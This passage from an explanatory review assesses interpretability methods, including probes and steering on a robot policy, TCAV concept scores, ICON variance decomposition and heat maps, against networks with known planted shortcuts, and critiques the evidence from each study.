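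A score near zero, though, may mean either that the network doesn't use the property or that the regression found a poor direction. For the Euler number, the fit varied so much between repetitions that Graziani and colleagues suspected the vectors were random. They used ordinary least squares and few images, and recent work suggests that probes can easily yield poor directions under these conditions.

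### Does a robot know how far it has got?

For a robot policy, progress through the task is a natural target. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, published in August 2026, studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images, the arm's position and a written instruction. The target was the fraction of the run still to come at step t of a successful run with T steps:

τ = 1 − t/T

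The target falls from 1 at the start of a run to 0 at the end. This makes labelling easy, but it equates progress with time. If the arm hovers without moving for the first half of a run, the task still counts as half done.

The study tests whether progress is weakly or strongly decodable. It is weakly decodable if the probe works on new runs like those used to fit it, and strongly decodable if the same probe still works when someone changes an input such as the instruction. The study adds steerability as a third, more demanding criterion. Progress is *steerable* if changing its value inside the network makes the robot act as it would at the corresponding stage of the task.

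Weak decodability was easy to show. A probe on an early layer reached an R² of 0.95. On a single task, a probe fitted to the representation had an MAE of 0.103, compared with 0.25 for always guessing 0.5. A linear probe fitted directly to the raw inputs had an R² of about −2,628. The researchers take this as evidence that the network's processing makes progress decodable. But the probe may also have overfitted its 50 training runs, so its score is a poor measure of what the raw inputs contain.

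The same early-layer probe failed the test of strong decodability. When the researchers changed the instruction from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" but kept the same images, the probe's output hardly changed, even though an arm reaching for the pear makes no progress on the new task. The probe itself seems to have relied on a shortcut, since the images alone were enough to predict progress in its training data.

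The researchers then trained a second probe on a deeper layer, using data that included swapped instructions labelled as no progress. Its output stayed near 1 after a swap and fell as it should under the original instruction, but its R² was only 0.33. They count this as strong decodability, but by their own definition the probe should handle changed inputs without retraining, and this one was trained on such changes. The result shows that the representation contains information about the instruction as well as the scene, but it is weaker evidence that the network combines them into a measure of progress.

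To test steerability, they shifted the representation z along the probe's weights w:

z̃ = z + (Δ/‖w‖²) w

This changes the probe's reading by exactly Δ. They chose Δ to make the robot appear a fifth of the task further along. Probes on later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those it should take later in the task. The test covered one direction, one layer and one size of shift, in five demonstrations. It also used the early-layer probe, which had not responded to the instruction, so no single probe passed all three tests.

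The failure may occur because no fixed direction represents progress. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that, in robot policies, the direction for a physical quantity depends on the sequence of actions. A direction that represents progress while the arm is reaching might then stop representing it while the arm is lifting.

The robot's behaviour also shows that information about the instruction can be present without controlling its actions. When the researchers named a different fruit, the robot still reached for the original one in all ten trials. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found the same with four policies in a simulator. After the instruction changed, the simulated robot went for the original object in 86.5–98.3% of trials and the newly named one in 0.5–13.0%. Linear probes could still identify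 the new object accurately from the policies' representations.

A progress probe can be useful even if the policy ignores progress. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan et al., 2026) used one to detect failures by comparing its reading with the usual length of a successful run. If a task usually takes 100 steps, 40% should remain at step 60. A reading of 70% remaining means the robot is behind schedule, and a large enough gap triggers an alarm. In simulation, this method separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUC of 0.909, although the probe was trained only on successful runs.

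Some of that may come from elapsed time alone. A run fails if the robot doesn't finish within a time limit, so failed runs tend to last longer, and the gap grows with time even if the probe's reading stays constant. Comparing the probe with a monitor that uses only elapsed time would show how much the probe adds. On a real robot, the average AUC for individual moments was 0.78. For pouring coffee beans, where a failure may change only a small part of the image, it was only 0.26, which is worse than guessing.

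Bhardwaj and colleagues also compared π0.5 with PaliGemma, the vision-language model it is built on. Progress probes had an R² of 0.83 on π0.5 and 0.69 on PaliGemma. Training on robot actions therefore seems to make progress easier to decode, though much of the information was already available in PaliGemma.

### When a good probe points the wrong way

Steering can also fail because of how the probe was fitted. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, November 2026) shows that ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a regression, can produce a probe that predicts well even though steering along its direction has almost no effect on the network.

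To see why, divide the representation into its principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which it varies. The probe's weight on each one is:

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Here cov is the covariance between that component and the target, σ² is the component's variance, n is the number of examples, and λ is the strength of a *ridge penalty*, which discourages large weights. Ordinary least squares has no penalty, so λ = 0 and the weight is cov/σ². If a component barely varies, dividing by its variance can turn a small accidental covariance into a very large weight.

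Suppose the network uses a component with a variance of 9 and a covariance of 3 with the target. It does not use a second component, which has a variance of 0.0001 and an accidental covariance of 0.001 with the target. The table shows the weights and how far each component moves when someone shifts the representation to raise the probe's reading by 1.

| | Weight on used component | Weight on ignored component | Shift in used component | Shift in ignored component |
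|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.33 | 10 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| Ridge penalty, λ/n = 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 3.0 | 0.09 |

Without a penalty, most of the variation in the probe's predictions still comes from the component the network uses, because the component it ignores hardly varies. But the probe's direction lies almost entirely along the ignored component. Shifting the representation in that direction changes the probe's prediction as intended and leaves the network's answer almost the same. With the penalty, a shift that changes the prediction by the same amount moves the used component about a thousand times as far.

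Emneby and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B, using the birth years of well-known people. In the representation of one person's name, they replaced the value along the probe's direction with the value for someone born in another decade. If the model uses that direction, its prediction should move towards the other person's decade. They compared the probes with distributed alignment search, which learns a direction from the effects of such swaps.

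| Direction | Error in decoding birth year | Error in predicted decade after the swap | Angle to the direction from distributed alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, best penalty | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

Both errors are mean squared errors, and the decoding error is calculated on standardised birth years. Swapping with the probe that decoded best left the error at 13.7, the same as without a swap. The ridge probe decoded less accurately but roughly halved the error after the swap. Too strong a penalty made the swaps less effective again.

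Testing the probe on new data may not reveal the problem. It did for Llama, where the unpenalised probe's decoding error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial prediction task, the unpenalised probe decoded new examples about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe, yet intervening along its direction had virtually no effect on the output. Researchers usually choose the penalty whose probe predicts best on held-out examples, as *World Properties without World Models* (2026) does. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty whose probe direction has the most accurate effect in an intervention.

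Neither of their networks processes images, and the formula applies to regression, not to probes that predict classes. A penalty doesn't guarantee that a probe finds a direction the network uses. Still, the result is a reason to distrust near-zero scores for regression concept vectors fitted without a penalty. The lack of an explicit penalty on the π0.5 probes might also help explain why the attempt to steer that model failed. However, the researchers fitted those probes in small steps and kept the version that did best on held-out runs, which can limit large weights much as a penalty does. Only a repeat with ridge probes would show whether the missing penalty contributed to the failure. The problem doesn't affect the age results of Brown and colleagues, who used only the probe's error, not its direction.

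## Concept scores and correlated audit data

The regression concept vectors of Graziani and colleagues extended Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. TCAV tests concepts that are either present in an image or absent, such as stripes on an animal or a ruler beside a mole. Unlike a probe's accuracy, a TCAV score depends on how the model's output responds to the concept.

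### How TCAV works

To measure how much stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score, researchers take four steps:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. These don't have to come from the training data, and for one class Kim and colleagues used only 30 images per concept.
2. Run the network on both sets and fit a linear classifier that separates their representations at a chosen layer. The *concept vector* v is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped images.
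3. For each zebra photograph x, calculate how fast the zebra score h changes as the representation moves along v: S(x) = ∇h · v.
4. Report the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. This is the TCAV score.

Suppose a representation has only two numbers and v = (0.6, 0.8). For four zebra photographs, the gradients ∇h are (2, 1), (1, −0.5), (−1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). For the first, S = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, and for the others it is 0.2, −0.2 and 1.1. Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. A TCAV score near 1 means moving along v raises the zebra score for almost every photograph, and one near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

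A classifier fitted to two random sets of images also yields a vector that can be scored. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the concept vector, typically 500 times, with different random images, and test whether the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

The second photograph counts as much toward the score as the first, although its S is ten times smaller. *α-TCAV* (2026) points out that this all-or-nothing count can also make the score unstable, and replaces it with a smooth function that depends on the size of S.

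Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on four networks trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a word written on it. The training sets differed in how reliably the word matched the picture. To estimate what each network relied on, Kim and colleagues tested it on pictures without words. For cabs, the networks did well without the words, and the picture had a higher TCAV score than the word in every network. For cucumbers, both accuracy without words and the picture's TCAV score rose as the words became less reliable.

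This test was easier than most real ones because researchers can rarely separate natural concepts as cleanly as Kim and colleagues separated the words from the picture. They fitted the vector for the words using images in which they had scrambled everything else, so the vector could not also encode the picture.

### High scores for unused concepts

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Each bar was red or green, so they could measure reliance on colour directly by recolouring every test image and recording the average change in the output. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. The network learned to ignore colour despite this correlation, and recolouring had no effect on its predictions. Its TCAV score for colour was nevertheless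 1.0, the highest possible.

The table shows their results for other mixtures of colours.

| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | Effect of recolouring | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

A concept can thus have a TCAV score of 1.0 whether it has a large effect or none. This is probably because most of the red bars are horizontal, so a vector fitted to separate red from green also points partly towards "horizontal", which the network does use.

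TCAV may find colour important even when the colours are balanced. *Best of both worlds* (2021) used the same kind of bars, with colour independent of orientation. The network classified every test image correctly, yet colour passed TCAV's significance test in two of three layers. The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but TCAV counts only their signs. Goyal and colleagues, however, found no importance for colour in their own balanced data.

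A concept can also score highly because it is correlated with another concept. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained a network to recognise striped triangles in artificial images where only triangles could be red. Red received a high TCAV score, but not when every shape could be red. They argue that the network probably didn't use red, since it found all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. This is weaker evidence than recolouring the shapes would give, because red guarantees a triangle in these images, and a network could use it as extra evidence while still recognising triangles of other colours.

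In their study of melanoma, a skin cancer, TCAV scores looked convincing even though the concept vectors behind them were unreliable. The scores suggested that a network used the same signs as dermatologists, and they mostly agreed across layers. But concept vectors made with random comparison images were only 50–65% accurate. Using comparison images that lacked the sign raised accuracy to 60–75%, but the vectors for opposite signs, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often the most similar to each other. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because the opposites shared the same comparison images. They concluded that neither set of vectors could support an interpretation.

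One precaution is to fit the vector on images from a single class, so that the concept can't be correlated with the label. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) says this is usually necessary for a suspected shortcut. One set-up in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) takes both concept and comparison images from benign lesions. This precaution doesn't help when the concept is correlated with another concept within the class.

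### A horse vector fitted without horses

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed in *Probing the Probes* that a common way to judge a concept vector, by how accurately its classifier detects the concept in new images, is unreliable. They fitted an ordinary probe for horses on a ResNet-50, ran it on images without horses, and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as horses. They then fitted a second probe to separate these 50 images from other images without horses, and tested it on images of horses.

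Across 148 kinds of object, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy and the ordinary ones 81%, while guessing would give 50%. The two vectors for the same object were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction). The vectors for sinks and toilets, which appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a vector can be accurate while relying entirely on spurious correlations, such as the pasture around a horse. That may be slightly too strong, because if some of the false alarms were cows, the second probe could have learned part of what a horse looks like. Still, neither probe's accuracy shows whether it detects the horse's features or its surroundings.

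They propose three measures of *alignment*, the degree to which a vector represents the intended concept:

- **Hard accuracy** is the probe's accuracy after they replace the background of each test image with a random one.
- **The segmentation score** is the share of the positive evidence for the concept that comes from inside the object's outline.
- **Augmentation robustness** measures how little the probe's reading changes, relative to the change in the representation, when they flip an image, remove its colour, add noise or replace its background.

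The last measure is hard to interpret. Nearly all the scores were above 0.9, but a random direction would also score close to 1, because a random direction in a space with so many dimensions is almost at right angles to any given change.

The table compares four ways of fitting the vector. "Pooled" versions give a feature the same weight wherever it appears in the image.

| Method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
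|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.16 |
| Ordinary classifier, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.19 |
| Difference between average representations, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.16 |
| Fitted to object outlines, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.23 |
| Mix of classifier and outlines, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.21 |

Pooling and outlines both help, and the mixed version somewhat improves accuracy on the hard images without lowering it on ordinary ones. But no method gets far above 50% on the hard images. Some of the drop from ordinary images may come from the unnatural look of pasted backgrounds, as with the shuffled photographs discussed earlier. Outlines work only for concepts that have a location in the image, so they can't be used for a patient's age or sex.

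### Dividing up a layer's variance

Even with better vectors, researchers still score one concept at a time. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICON decomposition* that this is the root of the problem. Their method instead divides the variance of a layer's representation among all the concepts at once. It needs an audit set in which every image is labeled for each concept and for the outcome, such as melanoma.

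It begins with *partial least squares*, a standard statistical technique. The technique finds two weighted sums, one of the activations in the representation and one of the concepts and the outcome, that vary together as much as possible across images. For example, one weighted sum of activations might rise and fall with a sum that is mostly "ruler" and a little "melanoma". The technique then subtracts this pattern from both sides and searches for the next one, stopping when a new pattern would add less than 1% to the total.

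It then allocates the variance of each pattern in sequence. The concept with the largest weight in the pattern comes first and receives all the variance it can explain. The next concept receives only what it adds to the first, and so on. Adding up the patterns gives each concept's share of the layer:

shares of all concepts + share of the outcome + unexplained share = 1

Suppose a pattern depends on rulers, which explain 50% of its variance. Skin markings have no effect on it, but their correlation with rulers is 0.8, so on their own they would seem to explain 0.8² × 50% = 32%. Crediting rulers first assigns them 50% and markings nothing, whereas crediting markings first would assign them 32% and leave 18% for rulers. The split depends on the rule that puts the concept with the larger weight first.

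### Testing ICON against known causes

Rane and colleagues tested ICON with ToyBrains, a program that draws simple artificial images from 16 adjustable attributes. They defined 100 concepts, of which only 15 affected the images and another 60 were correlated with one of those 15. By changing the attributes, they could measure how much of each layer's variance a concept caused. The error of an estimate is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. For instance, if the true shares are 70%, 30% and 0%, an estimate of 50%, 30% and 20% has an error of 0.20.

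| Layer | ICON's error | Best alternative's error |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (each concept's R² on its own) |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

Partial R² is the drop in explained variance when one concept is removed from a regression on all the concepts. The results come from 90 networks, each with 500 audit images and 30 concepts. ICON needed less data than partial R², which required about 5,000 images to match it at the layer before the output.

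As the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, a linear probe's score for the irrelevant concept increased 8- to 12-fold, while ICON's hardly changed. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the overall comparison put the probes and TCAV at a disadvantage because their scores are not shares of variance.

ICON's advantage also disappears at the output layer, which reflects reliance most directly. An auditor who only wants to explain the output may do just as well with an ordinary regression on all the concepts. The simulation also favors ICON's allocation rule because the 15 concepts that affect the images are independent of one another. Whenever two concepts are correlated, at least one of them is therefore irrelevant and should get no credit. If two correlated concepts both mattered, the rule would give the weaker one too little credit.

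### Artifacts in skin images

For a more realistic test, Rane and colleagues used ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 skin images with nine diagnoses. They removed the images that already showed the rim of a microscope lens, then inserted an artificial rim into 0% to 90% of the melanoma images and trained a network on each version. The rim added 0.2 points to the network's accuracy when it appeared in 10% of the melanoma images and 7.0 points when it appeared in 90%. ICON's score for the rim at the output rose from near zero to 43% of the explained variance.

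They then audited the clean network, which had never been trained on images with a rim, using test sets in which the rim's correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's score for the rim was below 1% in the last two layers on every test set. A linear probe's score for the rim rose with the correlation and reached 12%, compared with the 5.6% that an equal split among the nine artifacts and nine diagnoses would give. The TCAV scores stayed high and varied without a clear pattern.

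Correlation between two artifacts caused the same errors. One network had learned to use the rim but had never seen a timestamp. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%, even when the timestamp appeared almost only alongside the rim. TCAV's score for the timestamp ranged from 0.5% to 11% across test sets.

These results are good evidence that ICON raises fewer false alarms, but weaker evidence about how many shortcuts it misses. Rane and colleagues measured the learned shortcut only on a test set where its correlation with melanoma was 0.30. At a correlation of 0.94, the rim and the diagnosis would share nearly all their variance, and ICON might attribute most of it to the diagnosis even if the network relied on the rim. The expected score of zero is also an assumption. A network can't have learned to use a rim that was absent from its training data, but an unfamiliar black ring could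 still change its output.

### Checking the brain-scan findings

Rane and colleagues also audited two networks trained on brain scans from UK Biobank, a large health study. They used 30 concepts, including sex, income, blood pressure and scanner settings. With no known right answer to compare against, they checked the findings in other ways.

One network distinguished binge drinkers from people who never binge with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, and almost none of it to drinking once sex was accounted for. A probe also gave high scores to drinking, body mass index and past addiction. When the researchers retrained the network on people among whom sex and binge drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, eliminating about two thirds of the advantage over guessing. This supports ICON's result, although it tests a new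 network rather than the original.

The other network estimated people's age with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in the network's output to age and left about 22% unexplained. Apart from age, the probe ranked employment status highest. This is unsurprising because retired people tend to be older.

Rane and colleagues took the five concepts that each method ranked highest after age, eight in all, and tested them in two ways. First, they compared the network's error on people among whom the concept was unrelated to age with its error on a control group of the same ages. For the six concepts they could test this way, the two errors differed by at most 0.069 years (about 25 days), and no difference was significant. They couldn't form such groups for employment status, because the youngest age groups had no retired people, or for scan date, which ICON ranked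 highest after age.

They also tested whether the output was still related to each concept after accounting for age and the other seven concepts. The relationship remained significant for scan date, reaction time and drinking frequency, which were ICON's top three concepts, but not for the three concepts that only the probe had ranked highly. However, blood pressure, which both methods had ranked fifth, narrowly missed the significance threshold of 0.00625 with a p-value of 0.0065. ICON and this test also both look for relationships that remain after accounting for other variables, so some agreement between them is expected.

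### What a share of variance leaves open

ICON can only score concepts that someone has thought of and labelled. The share of variance left unexplained gives some indication that a concept is missing, but it also includes anything the layer represents nonlinearly, and ICON can't separate the two. In the skin networks, the 18 artifacts and diagnoses left about 80% or more of the variance unexplained at every hidden layer.

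A concept can also have a large share without the network using it. In the early layers of the clean skin network, ICON found the inserted rim because it was in the images, and later layers filtered it out. A concept with a small share can still be important, as Lampinen and colleagues found with features that are hard to compute. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following a concept through several layers and confirming any suspicion with a separate test.

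One such test is to edit the image, as Goyal and colleagues did with their bars. For images that are harder to edit, they trained a generative model to produce pairs that differ only in the concept. When 99% of horizontal bars and 1% of vertical bars were red, pairs generated from scratch gave an estimated effect of 0.59, close to the true 0.58, but editing real test images with the same model gave only 0.30. When 99% of horizontal bars and 50% of vertical bars were red, editing gave 0.04, while the true effect was 0.39. A poor edit can therefore hide a shortcut that a correlation-based score would have detected.

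## Heat maps tested on models with a known shortcut

A heat map scores every pixel for its importance to the model's output, so nobody has to name a cue first, as they do with image edits and concept scores. In principle, an unsuspected shortcut could show up as a bright patch on a part of the image that is irrelevant to the task.

### How the maps work

The simplest kind of map uses the gradient. For each pixel, it shows how fast the class score F changes as the pixel's value changes:

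M_i = |∂F/∂x_i|

SmoothGrad makes gradient heat maps less noisy by averaging the gradients over many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it carries the gradient back through the network.

*Integrated gradients* start from a baseline b, usually a black image. The method fades the real image in, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the pixel's distance from the baseline:

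M_i = (x_i − b_i) × average of ∂F/∂x_i between b and x

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the class score and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, until the pixels have received the whole score.

Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9, and a model's score is F = 3x₁ + x₂. The gradients are 3 and 1, so the dim pixel looks more important. In this example, integrated gradients from a black baseline and LRP both give 0.3 and 0.9, which add up to the score of 1.2, so the bright pixel looks more important. The gradient measures how much a small change to a pixel affects the score, while the other two methods estimate how much of the score the pixel accounts for.

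The best-known success of these methods came in 2019, when Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to a network that distinguished horses from cars. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the map highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class than in the other. The example helped to convince people that heat maps reveal what a network has learned. But it has no negative control, so we can't rule out that the map would also have highlighted the watermark in a network that ignored it.

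### Planting tags, stripes and blur

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports a test with both kinds of control. The study is four years old and used only convolutional networks, but its design is still a good template for validating heat-map methods.

Researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and identify ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images for one class, such as children before puberty.

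They then checked whether each network had learned the cue. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network had placed in other classes, added the cue, and counted how many moved to the cue's class. The *spurious score* is the fraction that moved, so it is 0.90 if 180 of 200 images move. They called a network a shortcut model if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and a normal model if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. These thresholds give clear positive and negative controls, but they leave out networks that rely moderately on a cue.

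Three measures compare the maps:

- The known-cue measure compares a shortcut model's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map, in which only the cue has any importance.
- The unknown-cue measure compares the maps of a shortcut model and a normal model on images without the cue. If they look alike, nothing in the maps will warn the user.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps on images with the cue. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map.

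For heat maps, all three measures use an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for two random ones. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows results for bone age, using the variant of the false-alarm measure.

| Method | Tag: known cue | Tag: false alarm | Tag: unknown cue | Blur: known cue |
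|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

For the shortcut models, every method highlighted the tag. But the normal models' maps also resembled the ideal map, even though adding a tag rarely changed those models' answers. On dog breeds, plain gradient maps matched the ideal map better for the normal models (0.76) than for the shortcut models (0.71). Guided backpropagation was the best at highlighting a known tag but also the most prone to false alarms. This is to be expected of a method that highlights conspicuous things regardless of what the network has learned.

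No method reliably detected the blur. But the ideal map for blur covers the whole background, so a map may score poorly just because it doesn't spread importance evenly over such a large area.

The unknown-cue results are harder to interpret. Similarity values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the maps of shortcut and normal models differed on images without a tag. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps would not reveal the shortcut. That is reasonable, because a user with one model has no other model's maps to compare. The measure also needs a baseline, such as the similarity between the maps of two normal models trained from different starting points.

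The study also tested TCAV, the concept score described in the previous section. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps. When the researchers scored only the concepts a radiologist would think of, such as the wrist and finger joints, they found no significant difference between shortcut and normal models. One proposed remedy is to cut images into segments automatically and treat each segment as a concept. This isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

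A third type of method ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. Shortcut models had more tagged training images at the top of the ranking when the test image was tagged, but a user would have to choose a tagged test image to notice. A common check of a ranking's quality is whether the top images belong to the same class as the test image. The shortcut models did better on this check, so it could give users false confidence.

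### Whether people notice

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge a dog-breed classifier. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| What participants saw | No warning: normal / shortcut model | Warning: normal / shortcut model |
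|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 |

Participants clearly rejected the shortcut model only when they had been warned and were shown concept scores from TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the user doesn't know the cue, and that only concept scores help when the user knows the cue and can see it.

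The medians are slightly more favourable to the explanations. Participants who received no warning rated the shortcut model a point lower than the normal one if they saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores, but not if they saw only predictions. These explanations may have raised some doubt, though a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from using the model.

### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected to the measures used in these tests. They invented an explanation method whose heat maps were pure noise, and it scored 0.965 out of a possible 1 on the known-cue measure. The measures also use different units for heat maps, concept scores and influential training images, so researchers can't use them to tell which type of explanation works best.

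Cardozo and colleagues instead measured how well a classifier could recognise a shortcut model from one of its explanations. For each cue, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal ones on pictures of simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on the remaining 60 models' explanations for new images. An accuracy of 50% would be no better than guessing. The table shows the classifier's accuracy when integrated gradients produced the explanations. The "unrelated images" don't contain the cue and come from classes not linked to it.

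| Planted cue | Flat shapes: all images | Flat shapes: unrelated images | 3D shapes: all images | 3D shapes: unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square in the corner | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise over the whole image | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

On 3D shapes, the classifier was almost always right, even for unrelated images, whose heat maps show no obvious sign of a shortcut. When given influential training images instead of heat maps, it was right 80–89% of the time on flat shapes and 68–87% on 3D shapes. Concept-based explanations generally did worse.

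These results are compatible with the user study because they show that the maps contain information, not that people can find it. They are weaker evidence about unknown cues than the paper's subtitle suggests. The classifier learned from dozens of labelled models with the same planted cue, and an auditor who could build such a collection would already know the cue. The classifier may also have used a general difference between networks trained on the two kinds of data, such as the typical size of their gradients. A more demanding test would train the classifier on models with one cue and test it on models with another.

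### One watermark, three training sets

The false alarms in the bone-age experiment suggest that heat maps respond to whatever stands out in an image. Clark and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They added a watermark, a pale, translucent logo, to the upper part of some photographs and trained small convolutional networks on three versions of the data. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced version, half of each had it, and in the third version none did. The table shows the average AUC of 25 networks per version.

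| Trained on | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested on images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The AUC of the confounded networks dropped sharply when the watermark stopped predicting the label, so they had learned the shortcut. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three test sets, which makes them a reasonable negative control.

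The researchers then made heat maps for every test image, with and without the watermark, and calculated its relative importance:

RIW = average importance of a watermark pixel / average importance of any pixel in the image

An RIW of 2 means that the watermark's pixels get twice the average importance. The next table gives the average RIW for cat images, first with the watermark and then without it. LRP-ε and LRP-αβ are two versions of LRP. The edge filter marks sharp changes in brightness and doesn't use a network.

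| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Networks trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 / 1.11 | 1.72 / 1.03 | 2.44 / 1.17 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 / 1.17 | 1.76 / 1.08 | 2.32 / 1.19 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 / 1.01 | 1.77 / 0.99 | 3.18 / 1.13 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 / 1.07 | 1.79 / 1.07 | 1.79 / 1.07 |

The heat maps highlighted the watermark for all the networks, most strongly for those that had never trained on it. Across the five methods tested, the watermark's presence in the image explained 45–67% of the variation in RIW, while whether a network had trained on confounded or balanced data explained only 2–3%.

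The second figure understates the effect of training, because half of the images in that comparison had no watermark. Among watermarked images alone, training explains roughly 10–20% of the variation, judging by the published averages and standard errors. That is still little help to someone auditing a single model, because the watermark would look bright in the heat map whichever way the model was trained.

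The high scores for networks trained without watermarks aren't necessarily false alarms. Their AUC fell from 0.898 to 0.871 on balanced images, so the unfamiliar watermark did affect their answers. Clark and colleagues don't report how much each network's output changes when the watermark appears. A spurious score for each network would show how much of the importance assigned to the watermark was justified.

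### Brightness as importance

Clark and colleagues found stronger evidence by reversing the encoding, so that 0 stood for the lightest pixels instead of the darkest. This does not change how the photographs look, and new networks trained with the reversed encoding were about as accurate as the old ones. With LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP, a relative of integrated gradients, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal for the confounded and balanced networks.

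The formula for integrated gradients may explain this. If the baseline is 0, a pixel's importance is its value times an average gradient. A white pixel has the largest possible value under the usual encoding but a value of 0 under the reversed one, so its importance there is 0. LRP-αβ, deconvolution (a method similar to guided backpropagation) and the edge filter still highlighted the watermark.

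A second experiment changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. In the confounded version, the researchers darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on these images had an AUC of 0.968 on similar images and 0.643 when brightness no longer predicted the class. The importance that four of the five methods gave to lightness depended mainly on how bright the test image was, whatever the training data. The fifth, deconvolution, gave more importance to lightness in altered images only when brightness had predicted the class in training, which is what a user would want.

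All these networks were small and convolutional, and the researchers used the default settings of each method. The results may not hold for other networks or for heat maps that work differently.

### Features that help without predicting the label

A heat map can also correctly highlight a feature that isn't a shortcut, such as a *suppressor*. A suppressor carries no information about the label, but it helps the model remove noise from a feature that does.

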